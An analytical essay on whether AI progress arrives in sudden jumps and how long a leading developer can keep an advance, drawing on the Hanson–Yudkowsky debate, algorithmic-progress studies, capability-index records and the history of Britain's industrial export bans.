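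The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare, with around five verified cases. A fuller search later found ten large jumps in 38 trends, but AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the true rate is probably lower. The group found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it regards the question as open.

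One reader of Hanson's blog offered the first atomic bomb as a counterexample. None of the many small improvements behind it produced a nuclear explosion alone, but together they raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons. Hanson's evidence therefore doesn't rule out jumps. Even if every idea is small, capability can rise suddenly when the result is useless until the last piece is in place.

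### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) offered a counter-example in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go made by the AI company DeepMind. It learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days using four of Google's specialised chips. It was also simpler than the earlier AlphaGo, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

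Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against two of Hanson's expectations. Hanson had expected AI to depend on large stores of accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero did better after DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson had also expected AI companies to rely on specialised components from many suppliers, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead, but DeepMind needed few such components. Yudkowsky argued that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, it was because Google had chips that others could not buy, because DeepMind had rare expertise, or both.

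Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. Hanson gave this limitation more weight. Computers have long been superhuman at narrow tasks such as sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another powerful narrow tool. He also compared it to a single large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He said two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

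Later developments in AI partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single language model can now write, program and solve mathematical problems without a separate component for each subject, which counts against Hanson's view that AI needs many specialised parts. But several companies have built such models with similar scores, which weakens Yudkowsky's idea that one laboratory would leave the others behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which assesses the predictions from their debate, concludes that Hanson probably did slightly better.

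Hanson also proposed a test that doesn't depend on one famous example. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, its most cited papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He pointed to a finding in *Science* that citations are distributed in nearly the same way across papers in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent AI research to follow the same distribution.

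But a measure that comes out the same for nearly every field may not be measuring lumpiness. Hanson soon noticed that this could happen if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose two fields each produce 100 advances, and the best is twice as valuable as the second best in one field but a thousand times as valuable in the other. If the best paper always gets the same share of citations, the two fields look identical. Papers also attract citations partly because they already have many, whatever their value. Hanson thought the rank explanation unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

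Citations also measure only published ideas. A company could make a large advance and keep it secret, or publish a modest one that everybody cites. The test is therefore weak evidence about jumps in capability, even if AI citations turn out as Hanson expected.

### Competition as a reason for smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that competition makes large jumps unlikely. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to make and almost as useful. If many people want the invention, somebody will build the worse version first, so the better version will be only a small improvement when it arrives.

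On this view, jumps are most likely where few people are working on a problem. The Wright brothers could surprise the world partly because hardly anyone else was working on powered flight and there was little money in being first. AI now attracts enormous investment, so Christiano expects companies to find and exploit each partial improvement.

Yudkowsky replies that the world often overlooks valuable opportunities. Just as governments failed to prepare for Covid-19 despite the obvious benefits, AI companies could ignore a promising method until one of them tries it and gets far ahead. The two men disagree mainly about how thoroughly competitors search. A forecaster could study this by checking, for each past jump, how many groups were working on the same problem and how good the second-best version was.

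Christiano's argument can hold even with only a few developers. Three companies pursuing the same goal could produce smoother progress than a thousand amateurs in a neglected field. But the argument assumes that companies can afford to build a slightly worse version of the best system, and fewer will do so if it costs almost as much to train. It also assumes that the slightly worse version is useful, whereas an atomic bomb that almost works is not.

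### Improvement after the original invention

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, offers some of the best figures on how much progress comes after an invention. He studied cracking, the splitting of heavy oil molecules to make petrol, and divided the development of each new process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and the beta phase covers all later improvements to the process.

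The table gives the labour needed for enough petrol to move 100,000 ton-miles of traffic.

| Process | Hours at first commercial use | Hours after improvement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) | 84% |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) | 64% |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | No figure | – |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) | 50% |

Two of the three new processes needed slightly more labour at first than the mature process they replaced. The Tube and Tank process started at 12.3 hours when the Burton process had already reached 9.1.

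Between 1913 and 1955 the labour requirement fell 140-fold. Improvements within the processes account for a 34-fold saving (6.2 × 2.8 × 2), and changes from one process to the next for about fourfold. Because savings multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms, and ln 34 ÷ ln 140 attributes a little over 70% of the reduction to improvements within processes. The true share is probably higher, because any improvement to the Houdry process before 1942 is counted here as part of the change to the Fluid process. But the series starts with the first Burton plant, so it leaves out whatever the Burton process saved over earlier methods.

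Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite Enos for the finding that most of the productivity growth came during the beta phase, when inventions were improved, and they liken his two phases to their own distinction between inventors and tweakers. Enos is more cautious, calling improvement "as significant" as invention, though he adds that it seems to have saved more inputs. He also counts building larger plants as improvement, and some of the savings came from other industries, so the gains in the beta phase reflect much more than the work of tweakers.

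Companies managed both small improvements and big steps. Three independent inventors separately thought of continuous cracking in 1909, but by the 1940s company research departments did most of the inventing. The largest saving from a change of process, a cut from 4.7 hours to 0.8, came from the Fluid process, which a group of oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey spent about six years developing to avoid Eugene Houdry's patents. But an independent consultant held the original patent on its central idea.

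### Why many contributors smooth a trend

If progress is the sum of many independent contributions, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. Suppose the typical spread of a contribution's value, its standard deviation, is three times the average value. Most contributions are then small and a few are large. The typical variation in the total, as a share of its average, is

3 ÷ √n

where n is the number of contributions.

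| Independent contributions | Typical variation in the total |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

When progress comes from ten contributions a year, some years bring almost nothing and others bring twice the average, whereas 10,000 contributions a year add up to about the same progress each year. This seems to imply that British industry advanced more smoothly than AI has, because it had thousands of inventors and AI has a handful of frontier developers.

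Here n is the number of independent improvements, not the number of companies. If five companies each combine 2,000 independent improvements, the field's total varies by 3%, the same as for 10,000 separate workshops. Each company's own total varies by about 7%. A forecaster who mistakenly set n to five would get 134% for the field, nearly 45 times too much.

The improvements within a company may not be independent, however. They share a budget, managers and often a single large training run, so one bad decision can delay all of them. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of contributions changes the formula to 3 × √((1 + 0.01 × (n − 1)) ÷ n), and the total of 10,000 contributions then varies by 30% instead of 3%. Separate workshops can also share causes of delay, such as a coal shortage. Concentration may well make AI progress more uneven, but only to the extent that it makes improvements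 succeed or fail together.

The calculation also assumes that no single contribution is enormous. If one contribution is worth 2,500 ordinary ones, it makes up a fifth of the total even in a year with 10,000 contributions.

### Two innovations behind most of the measured gain

AI appears to have had advances of about that relative size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which innovations had made training language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but it could not determine which methods were responsible.

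Gundlach and colleagues started with ablation, which means removing one feature of a model, or replacing it with an older version, and retraining the model. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text equally well. Most single features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

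This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some innovations save more compute at larger scale, so they trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one that took more compute. By contrast, refinements to the Transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

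The other innovation with a growing benefit was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The Kaplan rule, published in 2020, recommended too little data for large models, and the Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022. The next table shows how much each change contributes when Gundlach and colleagues project their results to the compute that notable models used in 2023.

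| Change | Estimated saving | Share of the total (by logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. This is much lumpier than Hanson's general picture, but the result depends heavily on extrapolation. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The curves behind the projection start at 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 1.3 × 10²² used for the 2023 figure, and nobody trained an LSTM with anywhere near that many operations.

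Over such a large range of compute, a small error in a curve's slope can cause a large error in the estimated advantage. Suppose a tenfold advantage grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.25. After a millionfold increase in compute, the advantage is 316-fold. If the true power is 25% lower, the advantage is only about 130-fold, and if it is 25% higher, about 750-fold. Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in slope by 25% each way and found that the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. Their ranking of the innovations is therefore more reliable than the figure of 352. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

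The 88% also covers only the gains the study could explain. If a long series of small improvements produced the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, the two innovations' share falls to about 72%. The estimate of the Chinchilla rule's contribution is especially uncertain because it assumes that developers had been following the mistaken rule, and nobody knows how many were.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Enos's comes from how each study assigns credit. Enos counted savings from larger plants as improvement, whereas Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with savings that appeared only when developers trained larger models. They estimate its advantage at 2017 compute levels at about 77-fold. If only that advantage counts as the original invention, the invention's share of the reconstructed gain falls from 72% to roughly half, and later improvement and growth account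 for the rest. A forecaster comparing the two industries has to assign credit by the same rule in both.

The Transformer also shows how a large idea can produce fairly smooth progress. Its advantage grew as companies bought more compute, so its benefits arrived over many years. Google's researchers published it and every frontier developer now builds on it, so no one company got all of those benefits.

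A large company is still better placed to discover an idea like this. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a small group could reasonably reject it.

### The size of steps in AI capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures jumps in public releases directly, though imperfectly. From GPT-4 through GPT-6 Astra, 26 models set records, giving 25 steps with a median of 1.2 points. The two largest steps, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 in late 2024, made up 29% of the total rise.

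These figures depend on what counts as a step. The second and third rows below count only the best new record on any one day. They use an earlier Epoch AI table, whose records end with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Choice of series | Steps | Median step | Share of the rise from the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 1.2 points | 29% |
| Best record of each day, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 2.0 points | 35% |
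| The same, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 2.0 points | 40% |

The last row includes the step up to GPT-4, which the other two rows leave out. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 and GPT-4 scored 126. That step of about 13 points is twice as large as any later one, so a series that begins with GPT-4 makes progress look smoother than it was.

If step sizes followed an exponential distribution, in which small steps are common and large ones are rare, the two largest of 25 steps would make up 27% of the total on average, and the median step would be about 1.1 points. The actual series, in which the two largest make up 29%, is very close to this. It is much less even than a series of equal steps, where any two would make up 8%, but no lumpier than a simple random pattern.

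Most of the steps are also too small to measure well. Epoch AI's 90% intervals often extend two or three points in each direction. In 15 of the 17 steps in the second row, the new record holder's interval overlaps with the old one's. The two exceptions are the largest steps, o1-mini (which came out on the same day as o1-preview and scored slightly higher) and o1.

It is more reasonable to count those two models as one advance that OpenAI released in two parts, because both came from the introduction of reasoning models and o1-preview was an early version of o1. On that count, they are not the two large advances in a row that Hanson said would be stronger evidence of lumpiness, even though one came right after the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as ten times more compute for the main phase of training, so a large idea did coincide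 with a large gain in capability here.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of extra progress at the earlier rate. Before April 2024 the best score rose by about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Between June and December 2024 it rose by 12.7 points, when the earlier trend predicted about 4. The extra 8.7 points equal roughly 13 months of progress at the earlier rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its mark of a large jump. That threshold is a little too strict for this series, because the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 amounts to only four and a half years at the earlier rate, so no single step could have reached ten.

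A lasting change in speed is different from a jump. Since April 2024 the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, almost twice as fast as before. Reasoning models account for most of the difference, since the best models without reasoning have improved by only about 6 points a year. If the whole gain since 2024 were a single jump, a forecaster would expect progress to return to its old rate, but so far it has not.

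### Release schedules and unreleased models

The size of a public step depends on how often companies release models as well as on how fast research advances. If capability rises steadily,

step size = points gained per year × years between records

At 15 points a year, the schedule alone can make the same research look smooth or jumpy.

| Release schedule | Time between records | Size of each step |
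|---|---|---|
| One company, every four months | 4 months | 5 points |
| Three equal companies taking turns, each every four months | 1⅓ months | 1.7 points |
| Three equal companies, all on the same day every four months | 4 months | 5 points |
| One company, every month | 1 month | 1.25 points |

When three companies take turns releasing models, they split each five-point step into three smaller ones. This doesn't make research any smoother, because capability rises at the same steady rate in every row. A single company that released a model each month would produce even smaller steps.

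The real series resembles the second row. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, a new record came every 53 days on average, with an average step of 2.2 points. Google's releases split some of OpenAI's larger steps into smaller ones. GPT-5.2 Pro beat OpenAI's previous best by 4.8 points but the existing record by only 2.0, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had come out three weeks earlier. With only OpenAI's models counted, the average step over the period rises to 2.8 points. Without competitors, OpenAI might also have released models less often, which would have made its steps larger still.

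The Decoder notes that newer jumps come more often but are smaller than those of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. In the model, this could happen without any change in research, because more frequent releases divide the same progress into smaller pieces.

People who follow only the numbered versions of one product see much bigger jumps. Epoch AI found large gains on the leading tests of the day from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but nine other models held the record between the two, and the largest single step was 6.6 points.

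Forecasters who see only released models can misjudge whether progress came in jumps. If a company's models improve steadily by 1.25 points a month but it releases nothing for eight months, the public sees a ten-point jump even though progress inside the company was gradual. The public can also miss a real jump. Suppose a new method raises a company's best internal model by six points in a week. If the company then releases three versions two months apart, each two points better than the last, progress looks smooth to the public.

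Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows why the date of public release can be the wrong one to use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The model does not appear in Epoch AI's series of records, so anyone watching only the ECI would have missed a possible cause of the spike. But the spike may exaggerate the change in capability, because organisations often wait for a fix before they disclose a vulnerability, and one month's total can include several months of discoveries.

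To find out whether research itself advances in jumps, a forecaster would need scores for a company's internal models, dated by when the company trained them. If those scores rose steadily while the public scores jumped, the release schedule caused the jumps. If both sets of scores showed a few large jumps, the forecaster could then ask whether they came from a new idea, a larger training run or many small improvements combined in one model.

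## Judging whether an advance can be kept in few hands

For more than a century, Britain tried by law to keep its industrial techniques at home. Foreigners obtained them anyway, but often took years to use them well, because a machine was of little use without people who could build and run it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate whether an advance will leak, how long it will stay in few hands, and what the leader can do in that time.

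### Britain's bans on emigration and exports

Parliament began restricting technology exports in the 1690s, when it banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine. An Act of 1719 outlawed industrial espionage and technology transfer more broadly, but France kept recruiting key workers and acquiring British machinery, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) lists later Acts on textile machines, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather.

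One of the most successful recruiters was John Holker, a Lancashire Catholic who supported the exiled Stuart kings. He moved skilled workmen from Lancashire to the new cotton industry at Rouen. In 1756 he became France's inspector-general of foreign manufactures, a job that, according to Meisenzahl and Mokyr, included recruiting more British workers. Parliament responded with further Acts, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, an article from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites.

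People left Britain despite the laws and the long wars with France. Some swore false oaths to get past the officials. Jeremy found few documented cases, but Samuel Mearbeck, who had taken his cutlery tools to Boston, told customs officers there that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports that about 16,000 British artisans arrived in France in 1822 and 1823, just before Parliament lifted the emigration ban in 1824.

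The ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, William Gladstone told the Commons that exporters shipped machines in pieces. If customs officers seized one piece, hardly anyone else wanted it, so the owner could buy it back for a nominal sum and then export it. The list of banned machines also left out new and valuable ones. Hansard also records that in the Lords, the Earl of Dalhousie quoted a witness who boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle piece by piece.

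The Earl of Stanhope, who wanted to keep the ban on exporting machinery, argued that the case for repeal contradicted itself. Ministers claimed that smugglers already took out whatever foreigners wanted, but also that repeal would bring British machine makers many new orders. A group of machine makers, who had an interest in giving a large figure, had told Gladstone that repeal would bring Lancashire at least £300,000 of orders, ten times what they expected under the ban. The ministers' claims could both be true if the ban failed to keep designs in Britain but still led law-abiding buyers to order elsewhere.

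Many of those buyers went to Belgium, whose machine exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to an average of £146,000 over the five years before the debate. Gladstone blamed the ban for this growth. He also cited a report that machine makers in Zurich had stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules and Lancashire could compete. A ban can therefore help create the foreign competition it is meant to prevent.

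### The people who carried the techniques abroad

Samuel Slater left England in 1789, aged 21, after an apprenticeship with Jedediah Strutt, one of Richard Arkwright's early partners. He had memorised the design of Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In Rhode Island, Almy & Brown had already bought a 32-spindle machine of Arkwright's type, but nobody there could make it work. Slater decided it was unusable, searched for a long time for someone who could make iron parts, and built new machines. The new machines were running by 1791, about twenty years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. By 1815 there were 140 cotton manufacturers within 30 miles of Providence.

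William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, first went to Russia, where the tsar imprisoned him for failing to finish a model on time. He then tried Sweden. In Hamburg he offered to return to England rather than help the French, in exchange for a pension. After six months without a reply he moved on, and in 1799 he began building wool-spinning machines at Verviers, in what is now Belgium. Meisenzahl and Mokyr describe his family's works as the most successful of its kind on the Continent. Giving Cockerill a pension might have delayed Belgium's machine industry more than the export laws did, though someone else could have taken his place.

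The earliest machines were the easiest to copy. A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, which was a simple wooden frame, but most later machines needed accurate metalwork and skilled operators. When Lieven Bauwens of Ghent smuggled a spinning mule out of Britain in 1798, nearly twenty years after its invention, he also brought skilled workers.

Foreign employers paid for this skill for decades. James Lever, who prepared cotton for spinning, earned £2 a week at a French mill in 1822, about 18% more than his 34 shillings at home. As late as 1840, a British official reported that most of the foremen in the cotton mills around Vienna were English or Scottish. But local workers did learn. By 1824, a works in Chaillot, now part of Paris, employed only five or six Englishmen, and its owner said French workers were easier to manage.

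The export laws explain only part of these twenty-year delays, because war, revolution and lower wages also gave foreigners less reason or opportunity to build spinning mills. The cases of Slater and Bauwens show that technology moved slowly even when someone was determined to move it, but we can't tell from them how much sooner it would have moved without the laws.

### Secrets inside the factory

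Some manufacturers relied on secrecy instead of the law. Meisenzahl and Mokyr give the example of Titus Salt, who solved the problems of working alpaca wool, never patented his processes, and became the richest man in Bradford. Thomas Hancock kept a process for making rubber secret inside his factory. Benjamin Huntsman also tried to keep his method of making high-quality steel in crucibles secret, but it eventually leaked.

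A customer could examine Salt's cloth without learning how he had made it, which may be why secrecy worked better for him than for the makers of easily copied textile machines. But Huntsman's secret was also a process, and it still got out, so a few anecdotes can't show how often secrecy works. History books also leave out any secret that nobody ever discovered.

Even a short head start could be profitable. William Aspdin worked out how to make true Portland cement in the early 1840s and did not patent it. Within about two years Isaac Johnson had a better product. Aspdin prospered for a while, but he went bankrupt in 1855 and lost his works to Johnson.

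### How AI advances spread

AI developers also hire one another's staff, copy one another's products and try to keep secrets. The main difference from industrial Britain is that a finished model is a computer file, so a copy works exactly as well as the original. How well a copied spinning machine worked depended on the skill of the mechanic who built it.

| Channel | What spreads | What stays behind |
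|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods and test results | Compute, data and most failed experiments |
| Staff moves | Practical know-how, including what failed | Compute, data and the rest of the team |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Much of the model's behaviour on the tasks copied | The parameters, the training method and the means to go further |
| Open-weight release | A working model that outsiders can modify | Compute, and usually the training data and full method |
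| Theft of the parameters | The same working model | Compute, know-how and later improvements |

Publication can spread advances widely, since most of the innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek's V3 model came from outside the company. But a method helps most where there is enough compute to use it. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a large company could gain more from the same paper than a small one. Developers can prevent this spread by not publishing their methods, although rivals may rediscover them.

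Employees hired from a rival bring knowledge that papers usually omit. Suppose a company spends $5 million on each of 40 experiments, and only one gives a useful result. A competitor that hires someone who remembers which one can repeat it for $5 million instead of spending $200 million on the search. But the new employee doesn't bring the former employer's data centre, just as Slater arrived in America without any mechanics.

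In what is often called distillation, a company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever seeing the rival model's parameters. Each answer the leader sells can become training material for a competitor, a weakness that Salt's cloth did not have. The leader can limit how many questions a customer asks or close suspicious accounts, but the only certain way to stop distillation is to stop selling access. Distillation can help a follower approach the leader on the tasks it copies, but the follower needs some other source of improvement to go beyond the leader.

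An open-weight release lets everyone with suitable hardware use the model immediately, and the developer can't recall the copies. Outsiders get the capability even if they could never have trained the model themselves, as in the Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3.

Theft can have nearly the same effect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second could move it in about 22 hours. But a thief with 1% of the leader's chips can run only about 1% as many copies at the same speed. That may be plenty for a cyberattack but far too little to serve a billion users or match the leader's research.

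### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

The lag seems somewhat longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the June 2026 data, the open-weight developers Z.ai and Moonshot were six to nine months behind the best model. Measurement error could explain some of the difference, since changing one model's score by two or three points changes the lag by about two months. A forecaster should check whether an estimate is an average over several years or the latest gap, and which models it includes.

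Those lags also start from public release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that, the company has had a seven-month lead. Competitors that watch only public releases will underestimate the lead.

Other leading companies can match an advance long before companies outside the leading group do. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a month apart on the ECI. The evidence suggests that one company can keep a general lead for weeks and a handful of companies can keep one for several months.

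### When low-budget developers catch up

Whether a cheap model can catch up with an expensive one depends partly on how people measure performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training stays constant with a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so their effective compute (compute adjusted for these improvements) grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

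The difference in their performance after t years is

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

where P is the measure of performance, C₀ is the effective compute they both start with, and b and a are the yearly growth factors for the frontier developer and the low-budget one. If P has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the difference always shrinks to zero in the end, because both developers approach the same limit. If P has no maximum, Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures that grow steadily enough, the difference vanishes only when P grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. That is extremely slow. The length of task that a model can complete has grown much faster than this, so on that measure the frontier developer stays ahead.

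In the example below, both models initially fail at 20% of the steps in a task. Effective compute grows fourfold a year for the low-budget developer and sixteenfold for the frontier developer, and each fourfold increase halves the failure rate. The last two columns give the number of steps that each model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake.

| Year | Success per step, low-budget | Success per step, frontier | Steps, low-budget | Steps, frontier |
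|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 95% | 98.8% | 14 | 55 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 27 | 221 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 99.98% | 111 | 3,549 |

After five years the two models differ by only 0.6 percentage points on single steps, but the frontier model can complete tasks 32 times as long. The low-budget developer also falls further behind in time, reaching the frontier's first-year level after two years and its second-year level after four. Real progress would probably be slower than the table shows. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law, which would turn each year in the table into more than three.

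The right measure depends on what someone wants the model to do. A cheap smartphone can beat any human at chess, so a stronger program makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat people. Some dangerous abilities work the same way. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add less harm than reaching that level did. A low-budget developer will probably get there eventually, but the leader's head start gives everyone else time to prepare, as when Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos to fix software flaws before its public release.

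These results concern the long run and don't show when a cheap AI system will catch up. Even where the gap eventually closes, it widens first. If frontier developers keep their best methods secret, others will also catch up more slowly than the model assumes. On the other hand, open-weight developers can increase their budgets. The short lag of 2026 may reflect their growing spending as well as shared progress. If so, it is weak evidence that a developer on a fixed budget can keep up.

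### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times, sometimes allowing sales of chips it had earlier blocked. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received roughly seven times as much compute as China since 2022. The controls probably explain part of this gap, but American companies also spent far more on data centres.

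Advanced chips are easier to contain than spinning machines were. Only a few companies can design and make them, and a mechanic can't rebuild one from memory. But people can still smuggle chips, and a company can rent them in another country without importing any. Counting the chips that cross a border therefore misses some of the compute a rival can use.

A shortage of chips can delay a rival without stopping it. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of an American competitor's compute and can use every improvement in methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the Chinese developer can match the American company's present results in about 1.8 years (3^1.8 ≈ 7.2), or sooner if it also gets more chips. The lags measured in 2026 were shorter. Two possible reasons are that the compute ratio between countries is a poor guide to the ratio between two particular companies, and that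 followers copy from the leaders' models.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can maintain a gap where more capability is always useful, but only delay a rival where performance has a ceiling or a fixed level is enough. A government that tries to keep a dangerous ability from a rival permanently will therefore probably fail. It has a better chance if it wants its own companies to run more copies of a model or complete longer tasks than a rival's can. Belgium's machine makers illustrate a risk of export controls, which is that buyers who can't get chips from the leader have a stronger reason to pay for an alternative.

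### What a lead is worth

The same delay is worth more when technology improves faster. For a capability that keeps doubling at a steady rate,

leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If productivity across the British economy grew by 0.5% a year, a plausible rate for the period, it would take 139 years to double. A twenty-year lead would then mean only about 10% higher productivity. If an AI capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead means twice the capability.

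| What improves | Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead | Advantage from a twenty-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| British productivity, at 0.5% a year | 139 years | 0.2% | 10% |
| Steam-engine fuel efficiency, at 5% a year | 14 years | 1.6% | 165% |
| Algorithmic efficiency in AI, at threefold a year | 7.6 months | 44% | – |
| An AI capability that doubles every four months | 4 months | 100% | – |

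Comparing the first and last rows exaggerates the contrast, because one covers a whole economy and the other a single capability. The second row is a fairer comparison with AI because it tracks the best steam engines during Watt's early years. An AI capability that doubles in four months still gains about 60 times as much in that time as those engines did.

A large technical advantage can also be worth little in money. Gladstone estimated that good foreign-made machines cost 20–30% more than British ones. Opponents of free export themselves put the cost of machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced, so the higher price added at most 1.5% to the cost of foreign cloth. After allowing for transport and tariffs, Gladstone calculated that repeal would save foreign manufacturers only 0.25–0.5%. His calculation was based on machine prices, so it left out any harm from a shortage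 of skilled operators.

The same reasoning applies to a company that uses AI. If a better model halves the cost of work that makes up 5% of the company's budget, the company saves 2.5% of its budget, but it saves 40% if that work makes up 80%. A lead in AI therefore becomes more valuable as AI does a larger share of the work.

Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. One of his examples in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022) is the puddling process for wrought iron, which Britain developed in the late 1700s. It did little for economic growth until about 1815, when iron machinery came into wide use. Later in the 1800s, the United States gained more from machine tools than Britain, France or Germany because its industry adopted them more widely, even though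 all three had more advanced science. Ding suggested that AI might likewise take four decades to affect national productivity. That is a good reason to doubt that a few months' lead will decide which economy is richest. It is less relevant to cyberattacks or AI research, where a company can use a new model at once without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

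In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. He compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that change takes days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

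The formula shows how fast progress would have to be.

| Doubling time | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2 months | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 month | 16-fold | 128-fold |
| 1 week | Over 100,000-fold | Over a billion-fold |

A twofold advantage is valuable, but it is hard to see how it would let anyone dominate the world. The figures in the last row would probably be enough to do so if they measured something like military or economic power. But no capability can keep doubling every week for long, and a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments could end the acceleration before any lead grew that large.

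The British case appears to support Robin Hanson's expectation that the gains will spread widely, but it is weak evidence against Bostrom. Meisenzahl and Mokyr say that Britain led the world in innovation for about a century before its dominance slowly dissolved. At 0.5% growth a year, Britain would have needed a lead of 139 years to become twice as productive as an equally endowed rival, so even perfect secrecy could not have produced the kind of advantage Bostrom describes.

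Whether Hanson's or Bostrom's prediction holds depends on whether followers speed up when the leader does. If the doubling time falls from four months to one and the lag stays at four months, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to sixteenfold. If the lag also falls to one month, the advantage stays twofold. Followers might use AI to copy advances faster, which would favour Hanson. But they can't build chip factories as quickly, and a leader that no longer needs the revenue could stop selling access to its models. Both would favour Bostrom.

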